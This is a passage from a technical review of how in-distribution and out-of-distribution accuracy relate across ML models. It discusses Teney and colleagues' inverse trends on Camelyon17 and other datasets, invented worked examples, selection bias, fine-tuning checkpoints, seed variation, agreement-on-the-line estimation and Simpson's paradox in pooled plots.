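Here $f$ is the frozen network, $h$ is the list of features it computes for a training image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th classifier. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ measures how strongly each feature affects the classifier's highest output. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the weights of the predicted class. The product of two gradients is large when two classifiers depend on the same features in the same way, so reducing the sum makes the classifiers use different features or use the same features differently. The team chose 24 classifiers and $\lambda = 10$ because these values gave a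 wide range of ID accuracies. Using the same seeds and training lengths as before, the team trained 24,000 more models.

Teney and colleagues plotted each of the ten frozen networks separately. Among the ordinary classifiers, the new seeds made little difference, but the number of epochs mattered. In nearly every plot, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. But the ordinary classifiers covered a very narrow range, and each axis in the enlarged plots spans only about two percentage points.

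The classifiers trained to differ covered a much wider range and extended the same pattern. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell. Some of these classifiers had higher OOD accuracy than any of the ordinary ones for the same network, but lower ID accuracy. The pattern was clearer for some of the ten networks than for others, partly because even this method left large areas of the plots empty.

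The team then tested whether the choice of models could explain why Wenzel and colleagues had seen only a vertical line. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for at least ten epochs and plotted the ten networks together. The plot showed a vertical line instead of the falling trends.

Fixing training length at ten epochs removes most of the falling trend from the data, because differences in training length produced it. Pooling then hides what is left, because the ten networks differ much more from one another than the classifiers on any one of them do. The vertical axis has to run from 45% to 70% for some networks and from 65% to 90% for others, so a decline of a point or two within each network is invisible in the combined plot.

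### A rising and a falling line from the same test sets

An invented example shows how one pair of test sets can produce both trends. For a fraction $w$ of the images, a model goes by the background, which gives the right answer for 90% of the images in the ID set and 30% in the OOD set. For the remaining images it goes by the object and is right with probability $c$ on both sets. Its accuracies are then

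$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = 0.9w + c(1-w), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = 0.3w + c(1-w).$$

The left half of the table holds $c$ at 0.8 and varies how much the models rely on the background. The right half holds $w$ at 0.5 and varies how well they recognise the object.

| $w$ (with $c=0.8$) | ID | OOD | $c$ (with $w=0.5$) | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 70% | 40% |
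| 0.25 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 0.6 | 75% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 55% | 0.7 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 42.5% | 0.8 | 85% | 55% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.9 | 90% | 60% |

For each extra point of ID accuracy, OOD accuracy falls by five points on the left and rises by one point on the right. A straight line fits each set of models with an R² of 1 on the raw scale, and both sets include the model with 85% ID and 55% OOD accuracy. On the probit scale the lines would bend slightly, but the left one would still fall and the right one would still rise.

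Pooling can hide the trade-off here as well. Suppose a study plots nine models, one for each combination of $c$ = 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 and $w$ = 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The three models with the same $c$ form a falling line, but across all nine the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is +0.50, because differences in object recognition outweigh differences in reliance on the background.

The datasets still limit which trends are possible. If the background were right for 90% of the images in both sets, every model would have equal ID and OOD accuracy, and no choice of models could produce a falling line. The trade-off also depends on $c$, the accuracy of the alternative to the background. Relying more on the background raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy only if $c$ is between 0.3 and 0.9. At $c = 0.9$, every model has 90% ID accuracy while OOD accuracy ranges from 30% to 90%, so the line is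 vertical. Above 0.9, models that don't use the background are best on both tests.

Teney and colleagues similarly note that the best methods on Camelyon17 build in extra knowledge about the task and exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in the DenseNet experiment. So the falling trend reflects what one kind of model can do with the features it has, and better features can remove the need to choose between ID and OOD accuracy. The team also proved a simple version of the trade-off for linear regression, in which adding a spurious feature lowers the ID loss but raises the OOD loss if the feature becomes unreliable enough under the shift.

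### Five more datasets

To see whether Camelyon17 was exceptional, Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other datasets, without the method that pushes classifiers apart. They used ordinary training and some well-known variations, such as sampling rare classes more often or training on blends of two examples, running each method with ten seeds and plotting the model after every epoch. They reported inverse correlations on four of the five datasets, to different extents.

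| Dataset | Task | OOD score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign a research paper to one of 172 subject categories | Accuracy on papers from another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two classes of bird apart | Accuracy on the worst group | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | Trade-off after fine-tuning, almost none with frozen features |
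| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits by sex | Accuracy on another period, overall and in the worst five years | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
| WildTime-MIMIC | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Ranking score (AUROC) on another period | Mostly rising |

The arXiv result is the most persuasive because the test data are papers from a different period, the OOD score is plain accuracy, and the ID accuracies span roughly ten points. The models are small language models with every layer fine-tuned. ID and OOD accuracy traded off both across training methods and across the epochs of a single run, so stopping training at the best ID accuracy would generally have missed the best OOD accuracy.

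In Waterbirds, each bird appears on one of two kinds of background, and the link between bird and background reverses from the training set to the test set. The team found a falling trend both when they fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 and when they trained only a linear classifier on its frozen features.

Yearbook is a weak fourth case. Its portraits are of the kind that Holzinger and Colletti later used, and over most of the range, models that did better on the familiar period also did better on the other one. The two scores diverged only slightly, and only among models with nearly perfect ID accuracy. The team argue correctly that the leading models compete in this region, but an engineer who chose by ID accuracy here would lose little accuracy on the other period.

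Teney and colleagues also list hints of falling trends in other people's results, including results from language models that differ only in their random seed and from a subset of CIFAR images on which more accurate classifiers do worse.

### How far does the evidence reach?

On Camelyon17, the widest falling trends come from linear classifiers on frozen features. These classifiers can only reweight features the network already has, and the team chose the classifiers' settings to spread the models out. As far as they knew, no one had applied this method to whole deep networks, because of the computation required. The arXiv, Waterbirds and CivilComments results partly address this limitation, since they include networks with every layer fine-tuned. On CivilComments, the trade-off was stronger with fine-tuning than with frozen features.

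Some of the classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained had higher OOD accuracy than the ordinary ones, so a hospital with different stains would have a reason to prefer them. Anyone can build useless models that leave the line, for example by mixing in random guesses, but these classifiers are a more serious exception to the idea that all useful models share one line.

The narrow range of the ordinary classifiers is a greater weakness, because a change of two points in OOD accuracy matters little on a dataset where two training seeds can differ by 20 points. The change could also reflect peculiarities of the few slides in the test set. However, the enlarged plots use OOD validation data separate from the main OOD test set, and the direction was the same for nearly all of the ten networks. The decline is probably real, but it would be small without the specially trained classifiers.

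Worst-group accuracy, the OOD score for Waterbirds and CivilComments, is the accuracy on whichever group of examples the model handles worst, such as one kind of bird on one kind of background. It can fall while average accuracy on the same examples rises. Suppose that 90% of the examples belong to a common group and 10% to a rare one on which the model already does worse. If a change in training gains 2 points on the common group and loses 10 on the rare one, average accuracy rises by 0.8 points and worst-group accuracy falls by 10. Part of the trade-off on these two datasets may therefore come from comparing an average with a minimum, and would appear without any shift in the data. Training methods that favour rare groups are especially likely to produce this trade-off.

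Waterbirds also has the reversed correlation built in, so a falling trend there is close to what the dataset was designed to produce. It confirms that standard training can lead to a falling trend when the data allow it, but not how often real shifts allow it, which Wenzel and colleagues had left open. Camelyon17 and the arXiv abstracts are better evidence on that question because no one arranged their shifts to mislead a model.

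Teney and colleagues say that the frequency of inverse correlations is hard to estimate. Their six datasets are not a random sample, and the researchers had expected to find such correlations. Varying the training length also doesn't always reveal them, since the ResNet checkpoints on CIFAR-10.2 all stayed on a rising line.

Teney and colleagues explain these differences in a way that leaves a large role for the datasets. They order the patterns by the size of the shift. Mild shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 give a rising line, larger ones a vertical line or no trend, still larger ones a falling line, and the most severe ones a horizontal line near zero. They call this ordering informal, and the invented example suggests why it can only be rough. In that example the size of the shift stays the same, and whether the line rises, falls or is vertical depends only on the models.

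### A wider search for settings

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) provides an independent test of these claims. It compares five optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, and searches a wide range of settings for each. The comparison covers more than 20,000 models trained on ten image and text datasets. If earlier studies had missed falling trends only because they tried too few settings, this search should have found some.

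It found that the relationship was often not a straight line, even on the probit scale, though it was on DomainNet. On PACS and most of the other image datasets with several styles or sources, OOD accuracy rose faster at high ID accuracy. On CivilComments, OOD accuracy levelled off and barely improved with further gains in ID accuracy. This agrees with Teney and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, in which OOD accuracy peaked and then declined during fine-tuning.

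The only falling trend was on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits designed to produce one. Colour predicts the label during training and the opposite label in the test. Models trained with optimizers that use one step size for all weights learned the colours and did worse than guessing on the shifted digits. The best OOD accuracy was 34.0% with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but 89.3% with RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that models trained with adaptive optimizers memorised the training digits and so failed to learn the misleading colours.

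Teney and colleagues cite this study in their support because it shows a wider range of patterns than a straight line. Its results on falling trends are closer to those of Wenzel and colleagues, since none appeared on a natural dataset. However, the search was biased toward high ID accuracy, because an automatic procedure chose each new group of settings according to the ID validation accuracy of the earlier ones. The plots include every model trained, but the search was not designed to explore models that give up some ID accuracy. A decline confined to the top two percentage points of ID accuracy would also be hard to see in plots that cover the full range.

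The choice of optimizer affected OOD accuracy even at equal ID accuracy. Among models with high ID accuracy, SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, had better OOD accuracy than the adaptive optimizer Adam on 11 of 12 tasks. On CivilComments, the best OOD score was 60.1% with one form of momentum and 46.8% with Adam, although ID accuracy was similar. But on CIFAR-10.2, changing settings like the optimizer had only moved models along the line.

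### What selection by ID accuracy removes

Researchers who compare methods for handling new conditions usually pick the model from each training run with the highest accuracy on held-out ID data, because choosing with the OOD test set would be a form of cheating. This fairly measures what a developer without OOD data would end up with. But it discards the models with lower ID accuracy, so we cannot use the selected models to tell whether ID and OOD accuracy conflict.

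Among the models with $c = 0.8$ in the invented example, a researcher might keep only those whose ID accuracy is within one point of the highest. These models rely on the background for at least 90% of images, and their OOD accuracy is between 30% and 35%. The selection excludes the model that ignores the background, which has 80% accuracy on both tests. If the researcher plotted only the selected models, they would see a narrow strip at the right-hand edge and might conclude that ID accuracy is high everywhere and unrelated to OOD accuracy.

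Teney and colleagues make this criticism of *Back-to-Bones*, a 2022 study in which Angarano and colleagues compared vision networks and found that modern architectures did better under shift than methods designed for it. According to Teney and colleagues, Angarano's group kept only the models with the best ID validation accuracy and trained all of them for a fixed, large number of epochs. If a method gains OOD accuracy by giving up some ID accuracy, this selection would discard its best OOD models before the comparison. The result could still be right, but the selection relies on the two accuracies rising together, so the experiment cannot test that assumption. Teney and colleagues raise the same objection to a 2023 benchmark whose makers reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance among methods that all had 98% to 99% ID accuracy.

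Selection can also make a rising trend look tighter. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues raised the R² from 0.39 to 0.77 by stopping each model at its best ID validation score. They did not find out why this worked. It may be because the rule removes checkpoints from late in training, when ID accuracy has stopped improving but OOD accuracy is still changing.

Both sides recommend testing on more than one distribution. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on a second OOD dataset predicted accuracy on the OOD dataset of interest better than ID accuracy did, and gave information beyond ID accuracy. A developer who expects images from new hospitals could hold back one hospital's images for choosing the model and another's for the final test.

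## How do checkpoints, seeds and fine-tuning recipes change the trend?

A point on a scatter plot usually represents one finished model, but a training run also produces intermediate checkpoints, and repeating it with a new seed produces a different model. For networks trained from scratch, Miller and colleagues found that longer training moves a model along the line, while Teney and colleagues found cases in which extra epochs lower OOD accuracy. A pretrained network can instead rise above the line during fine-tuning and then return to it.

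### Above the line and back

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested pretrained networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned AlexNet, VGG and several ResNets from ImageNet on CIFAR-10, and took BiT models, large ResNets pretrained on Google's JFT images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Their baseline models were mostly the finished ones that Recht and colleagues had tested. For ImageNet-V2 this gives the line

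$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx 0.92\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) - 0.49.$$

Effective robustness generally grew during fine-tuning, peaked and then shrank towards the end. Networks with the same architectures trained from random weights stayed close to the line throughout. The pattern did not depend on the learning rate, the loss function or whether fine-tuning updated the whole network or only its last layer.

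A model can lose effective robustness while its accuracy on the shifted images rises. Suppose a checkpoint has 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 61% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts 57% on ImageNet-V2, so the checkpoint's effective robustness is about 4 points. If the finished model has 80% and 69%, and the line also predicts 69%, the effective robustness is gone, although OOD accuracy has risen by 8 points. Andreassen and colleagues found that both accuracies rose while effective robustness fell, so stopping when effective robustness peaked would have given lower accuracy on both test sets.

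A plot of finished models can therefore show a single line even when checkpoints from fine-tuning form an arc above it. This explains why Miller and colleagues saw ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stay on the common line. Whether a model returns to the line by the end of fine-tuning also depends on the test set. One BiT model returned to it on ImageNet-V2 but was still above it on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

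Effective robustness peaked higher in larger networks and with larger, more varied pretraining data. After pretraining on a much larger version of ImageNet, an extra round on the standard ImageNet classes lowered the peak on CIFAR-10.1 by about a point. Training on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave more effective robustness than training on 5,000 random ones, even in networks that started from random weights, but it lowered final accuracy.

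Models may lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because the influence of the pretraining data fades. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that changing the proportions of two data sources moved the line. However, a direct test did not support a simple version of this idea. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but it still lost its effective robustness.

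The model's errors changed too. Mania and Sra's explanation of the line requires that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. A BiT model near its peak violated this condition, correctly classifying about 10% (237) of the ImageNet images that no baseline model got right. After full fine-tuning, its errors overlapped with the baseline models' errors as much as usual. However, the CLIP model with a classifier fitted on ImageNet still made unusual errors while having almost no effective robustness, so a model can make unusual errors and still fall on the line.

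### Is a checkpoint above the line on every test set?

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether checkpoints that do unusually well on one shifted test set also do unusually well on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using either SNLI or MNLI, two standard datasets for this task. They then tested checkpoints on seven other datasets.

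For each OOD dataset $d$, they fitted a curve $f_d$ that predicts the OOD score of checkpoint $t$ from its ID score, and calculated the difference

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f_d(s_t^{\mathrm{ID}}).$$

These differences measure effective robustness, with the model's own checkpoints as the baseline. For each pair of OOD datasets, the team then correlated the differences, which gives a partial correlation that controls for ID performance.

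Two datasets could have a clear positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not have consistently stronger correlations. Some of this variation may be noise, because there were only three runs per model and many OPT scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Still, the results don't support treating effective robustness on one test set as a general property of a checkpoint.

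### When a run stops

A difference between two training methods can come from when their runs end. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compares two ways of passing on what a pretrained vision transformer (the teacher) has learned. Fine-tuned students start from the teacher's weights, while attention-transfer students start from random weights and learn to copy the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each image patch draws on the others. Earlier work had found attention-transfer students less robust.

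Ponnock trained small models on 100 ImageNet classes, with three seeds per method, and stopped each run when its ID accuracy levelled off. The attention-transfer runs, which differed only in seed, stopped at epochs 145, 220 and 290. Ponnock then repeated these runs for the full 300 epochs. The table shows the fine-tuned models' lead in robustness, in hundredths of a ratio explained below.

| Attention-transfer run stopped at epoch | Lead at the stop | Lead after full training | Lead at equal ID accuracy of about 88% |
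|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 220 | 3.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 290 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Most of the gap disappeared with longer training. But Ponnock defines effective robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and this ratio rises even when a model only moves up the usual line. On the ImageNet-V2 line above, the ratio is 0.82 at 70% ID accuracy and 0.86 at 80%. So an increase in the ratio during training doesn't show that a model is rising above the trend. Ponnock reports that the effect of training time becomes negative under the definition of Taori and colleagues, which agrees with the later part of the fine-tuning arc.

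Comparing models at equal ID accuracy avoids this problem, because both definitions then rank them in the same order. At about 88% accuracy, the two methods were nearly equal. But at 82.5%, the three attention-transfer runs had ratios from 0.437 to 0.480, so comparing a single pair of runs could have favoured either method.

### Averaging the weights of two models

Ordinary fine-tuning gains ID accuracy and gives up effective robustness. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced the WiSE-FT recipe, which keeps much of both. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those of the same network after fine-tuning, the new weights are

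$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Each value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives another classifier without further training. On five shifts from ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues reported OOD accuracies 4 to 6 points above earlier methods, and a gain of 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. Choosing at random between the two original models' answers could not produce these gains, because the resulting accuracy would always lie between theirs.

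This recipe can produce any number of models off the line. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) compares 33 such models, made from three CLIP networks, with 33 other ImageNet models, five of them trained to resist image corruptions. It examines which measurable property of a model best predicts its OOD accuracy.

Besides ID accuracy, the team tried measures based on the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves whose phases determine where edges appear. They gradually replaced some of one image's phases with another's and measured how erratically a model's predictions changed. The table gives the R² of straight-line fits that predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy or from this phase sensitivity.

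| Shifted test set | ID accuracy, CLIP | ID accuracy, others | Phase sensitivity, CLIP | Phase sensitivity, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| ObjectNet | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

On ObjectNet, ID accuracy predicts the OOD accuracy of the other models almost perfectly but explains only about half of the variation among the averaged CLIP models. Phase sensitivity explains much more of the variation for CLIP, but it fails as a general explanation because less sensitive models had higher OOD accuracy among the CLIP models and lower OOD accuracy among the others. The high values for CLIP also need caution because the 33 models lie on only three paths between a zero-shot and a fine-tuned network, so many properties that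 change steadily with $\alpha$ would correlate well. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues concluded that no known measure is consistently the best predictor.

### Pruning and added noise

The same team also varied the recipe for CIFAR-10 networks. They pruned three architectures by several methods, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and trained them on clean images, images augmented with AugMix, or images with added random noise. They fitted a separate line for each combination of architecture and type of training images, so the models on each line differ only in how they were pruned. The table gives the slopes on the probit scale, averaged over the three architectures, with the average R² in brackets.

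| Shifted test set | Clean images | AugMix | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.91 (0.92) | 0.91 (0.93) | 0.89 (0.86) |
| CIFAR-10 with altered contrast | 1.01 (0.87) | 1.25 (0.93) | 0.55 (0.54) |
| CIFAR-10 with random noise | −1.11 (0.23) | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.94) |

Each row uses the same test images. On noisy images, the trend is loose and falling for networks trained on clean images, but tight and rising for those trained with noise. The rising trend is unsurprising, because those networks saw similar images in training. On CIFAR-10.1, the type of training images made almost no difference to the slope. A change of recipe can therefore reverse the trend on one shift and barely change it on another.

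### One recipe, many runs

Changing only the random seed can have a large effect on accuracy under shift. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI 100 times. The models' accuracy on held-out MNLI examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They were then tested on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs on which shortcuts such as counting shared words give the wrong answer. On pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", the models had to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, and their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

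On a scatter plot, these models would form a vertical band about one point wide and 66 points high. They share their architecture, pretraining, training data and test sets, so none of these can explain the differences. HANS targets shortcuts, and this type of question is an extreme case, but Boglioni and colleagues also found more variation under shift than on familiar data in more recent models. When they fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter OPT model on 128 SNLI examples, ID accuracy was 96.1% with a spread of 0.1 points over three runs, compared with spreads of 3.9 points on MNLI and 5.6 on HANS.

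D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out ID data. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of illness from health records. For instance, ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their seed had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of corrupted image. ID accuracy can't guide the choice between such models, because the ID data do not determine which features a network should use.

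A fine-tuning recipe is a distribution of possible models, and a checkpoint is one draw from it. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) use this definition to propose "recipe cards", which report how often a recipe fails to reach a required score. They fine-tuned language models with 36 recipes, 59 times each, mostly to detect whether an answer to a question is made up. One recipe, using RoBERTa-large, had an average score of 0.884, but hardly any of its runs scored close to that. Most scored about 0.97, while 12 of the 59 fell below the required 0.70, some of them near chance.

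Choi and colleagues also calculate how many runs are needed to support a claim about failures. If a recipe fails 10% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $0.9^n$, which only drops below 10% at $n=22$. Five runs without a failure are therefore weak evidence that a recipe fails less than 10% of the time.

These scores come from each task's own test data, so they are not evidence about shifts. But such failures can distort a trend plot if researchers average accuracy over runs. For example, the invented line from the start of the report has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3 on the probit scale. If 80% of a recipe's runs reach 97% ID accuracy, the rest reach only 50%, and every run lies exactly on this line, their OOD accuracies are about 92% and 38%. The averages are 87.6% ID and 81% OOD, but the line predicts 77% OOD at that ID accuracy. The recipe therefore appears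 to have four percentage points of effective robustness that none of its runs has. Averaging the probit values instead would keep the point on the line.

### Estimating the line without labels

Developers often have no labels for images from new conditions, so they cannot measure OOD accuracy or fit the usual trend line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way around this using only the models' predictions. The agreement of two models is the share of images to which they give the same answer, right or wrong. The team plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement for pairs of networks on the probit scale. Whenever OOD and ID accuracy closely followed a line, OOD and ID agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

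For ImageNet-V2, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. At 80% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives an OOD accuracy of 68.7% and the agreement line gives 70.7%, so a developer who knew only the agreement line would overestimate by two points. On Camelyon17, where the accuracies are scattered (R² of 0.26), the agreements are scattered too (R² of 0.23). A developer can therefore use agreement to check whether the accuracies follow a line before relying on one.

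A more refined version of the method uses each model's own agreements. Let $p(h)$ be the probit accuracy of model $h$ and $q(h,h')$ the probit agreement of two models. If accuracy and agreement share a line with slope $a$, then

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h)+p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h')}{2} = q_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h,h') + a\left[\frac{p_{\mathrm{ID}}(h)+p_{\mathrm{ID}}(h')}{2} - q_{\mathrm{ID}}(h,h')\right].$$

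Each pair of models gives one equation in which only the left side is unknown, and three or more models are enough to solve for each model's OOD accuracy. The average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, but 5.5 on Camelyon17.

The matching lines do not follow from accuracy-on-the-line alone. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers had the same accuracy line as neural networks but different agreement lines. For networks trained from scratch, the method worked even with checkpoints from a single run. Its average error was then 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2, somewhat worse than with independently trained networks.

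Fine-tuned models are a harder case because they start from the same weights and may keep making the same mistakes. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned sets of models from one pretrained network, varying one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights of the last layer (the "head"), the order of the training examples, or which 10% of the examples each model saw. They also varied the number of epochs to get a range of accuracies. The table gives the average error of the estimated OOD scores as a percentage of the true score.

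| Shift | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to corrupted images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions on Wikipedia to questions on Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions on Wikipedia to questions on Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| MNLI to SNLI | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only random heads reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two sources of randomness, agreement still followed a line, but it was close to the diagonal. The models were less accurate on shifted data than on familiar data but agreed almost as often, so the method overestimated their OOD accuracy. The difference between sources was largest in the CLIP experiment, where Saxena and colleagues trained only the last layer. It was smaller when they fine-tuned the whole network, and the source hardly matters for networks trained from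 scratch for a long time.

The accuracies of the CLIP models followed a line with all three sources, so the recipe here changes the estimate of the trend but not the trend itself. Saxena and colleagues also fine-tuned language models from several families, including OPT, GPT-2 and Llama, and found that they shared one accuracy line despite their different pretraining text. The team suspects that the text collections were too similar to produce separate lines. The result resembles the one on iWildCam, where differences between CLIP's pretraining sources disappeared after fine-tuning. It contrasts with the separate loss curves that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for language models without fine-tuning.

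In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting OOD performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies. The agreement method reached 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 but −0.64 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank the better models lower. Many methods also did badly on three datasets with strong spurious features, probably because models that rely on such features are confident even when wrong.

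The type of pretraining also strongly affected how well the methods worked. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Yu and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with labels, contrastive pretraining without labels (MoCo), and CLIP. Three of the four leading methods improved steadily from labelled pretraining to MoCo to CLIP. Yu and colleagues suggest that models pretrained without class labels are less overconfident, which would make their predictions more informative. The agreement method, however, worked best after labelled pretraining. The comparison covers one dataset and two architectures, with five seeds per combination of architecture and pretraining, so the effect may differ on other datasets or architectures.

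## How do the number, spread and similarity of the models affect the correlation?

A high R² does not necessarily mean that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy precisely, because R² also depends on how widely the plotted models differ. Let $x$ be a model's ID accuracy and $y$ its OOD accuracy, both on the probit scale. Suppose that $y$ follows a line with slope $b$, and that models depart from the line at random with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

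$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+\sigma^2}.$$

$\sigma$ is the size of the prediction errors, while $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ depends on which models the researcher chose to plot. The table compares two invented samples of models, each with an average ID accuracy of about 76%. Both have a slope of 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$. An error of that size is nearly four percentage points for a model with 64% OOD accuracy.

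| | Wide sample | Narrow sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ID accuracy, probit scale | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ID accuracy of the middle two-thirds of models | 58% to 89% | 74% to 78% |
| R² | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy, for a random pair | 94% | 65% |

The correlation is weaker in the narrow sample, even though the line and the typical error are the same in both samples. Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and it matters when the line is used to choose a model. Baek and colleagues call accuracy-on-the-line useful for model selection, since models with better ID accuracy are likely to have better OOD accuracy. But an engineer usually chooses among a few strong candidates, which is closer to the narrow sample.

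Weak models can hide this problem. Suppose a plot has 20 strong models with ID accuracies around 84% and the same narrow spread, so R² is again 0.20. Adding just two weak models with 34% ID accuracy raises the expected R² to about 0.94. The weak models help establish the slope, but they give almost no information about which of the 20 strong models to choose.

On ImageNet-V2, the line is useful even among strong models because its errors are small. Mania and Sra report that none of 66 ImageNet models was more than one percentage point from the probit line. So if the line predicts that one of these models is more than two points better than another, the first model is actually better.

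Real results can also depend heavily on a few extreme models. In their study of aggregated test sets, Salaudeen and colleagues calculated both the ordinary correlation and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. On the full OOD set of CivilComments, the collection of online comments, the ordinary correlation was 0.98 and the rank correlation was 0.90. On a random 2,500 of the 52,823 comments, the ordinary correlation was still 0.93, but the rank correlation was −0.01. This would happen if most of the models performed about equally well and a few did far worse. The smaller test set would then be too noisy to rank the similar models, while the weak ones would keep the ordinary correlation high.

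A narrow range of ID accuracies can also hide a real linear trend. The architectures that Wenzel and colleagues compared on Camelyon17 had almost the same ID accuracy, so a low R² among them would be weak evidence against a linear trend over a wider range.

### Pooling can reverse a trend

A wide range of accuracies doesn't help if it comes from mixing groups of models that follow different lines. Suppose group A has five models with probit ID accuracies $x$ from 1.0 to 1.4 and probit OOD accuracies $y = x - 0.6$. Group B, trained on data closer to the shifted test set, has five models with $x$ from 0.4 to 0.8 and $y = x + 0.6$.

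| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% to 92% | 66% to 79% | 1 |
| Group B | 66% to 79% | 84% to 92% | 1 |
| All ten models | 66% to 92% | 66% to 92% | −0.64 |

The pooled covariance is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance of the group averages, or $0.02 - 0.09 = -0.07$. Both variables have a pooled variance of 0.11, so the correlation is $-0.07/0.11 \approx -0.64$. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Someone who trusted the pooled line would choose the model with the lowest ID accuracy, which has 84% OOD accuracy. The best choice is the group B model with the highest ID accuracy, which has 92% OOD accuracy.

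Shi and colleagues fitted a single line to models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, and it had a milder version of this problem on ImageNet-R. Pooling two groups of models can also produce a correlation that is absent within each group, if one group is more accurate on both test sets.

### A line made by models that always give the same answer

Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, found such a case in tables of survey data. They trained classifiers on data from California to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on other states and Puerto Rico. They trained some classifiers on the original table. For others, they turned each row into a sentence and used a language model to convert it into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding.

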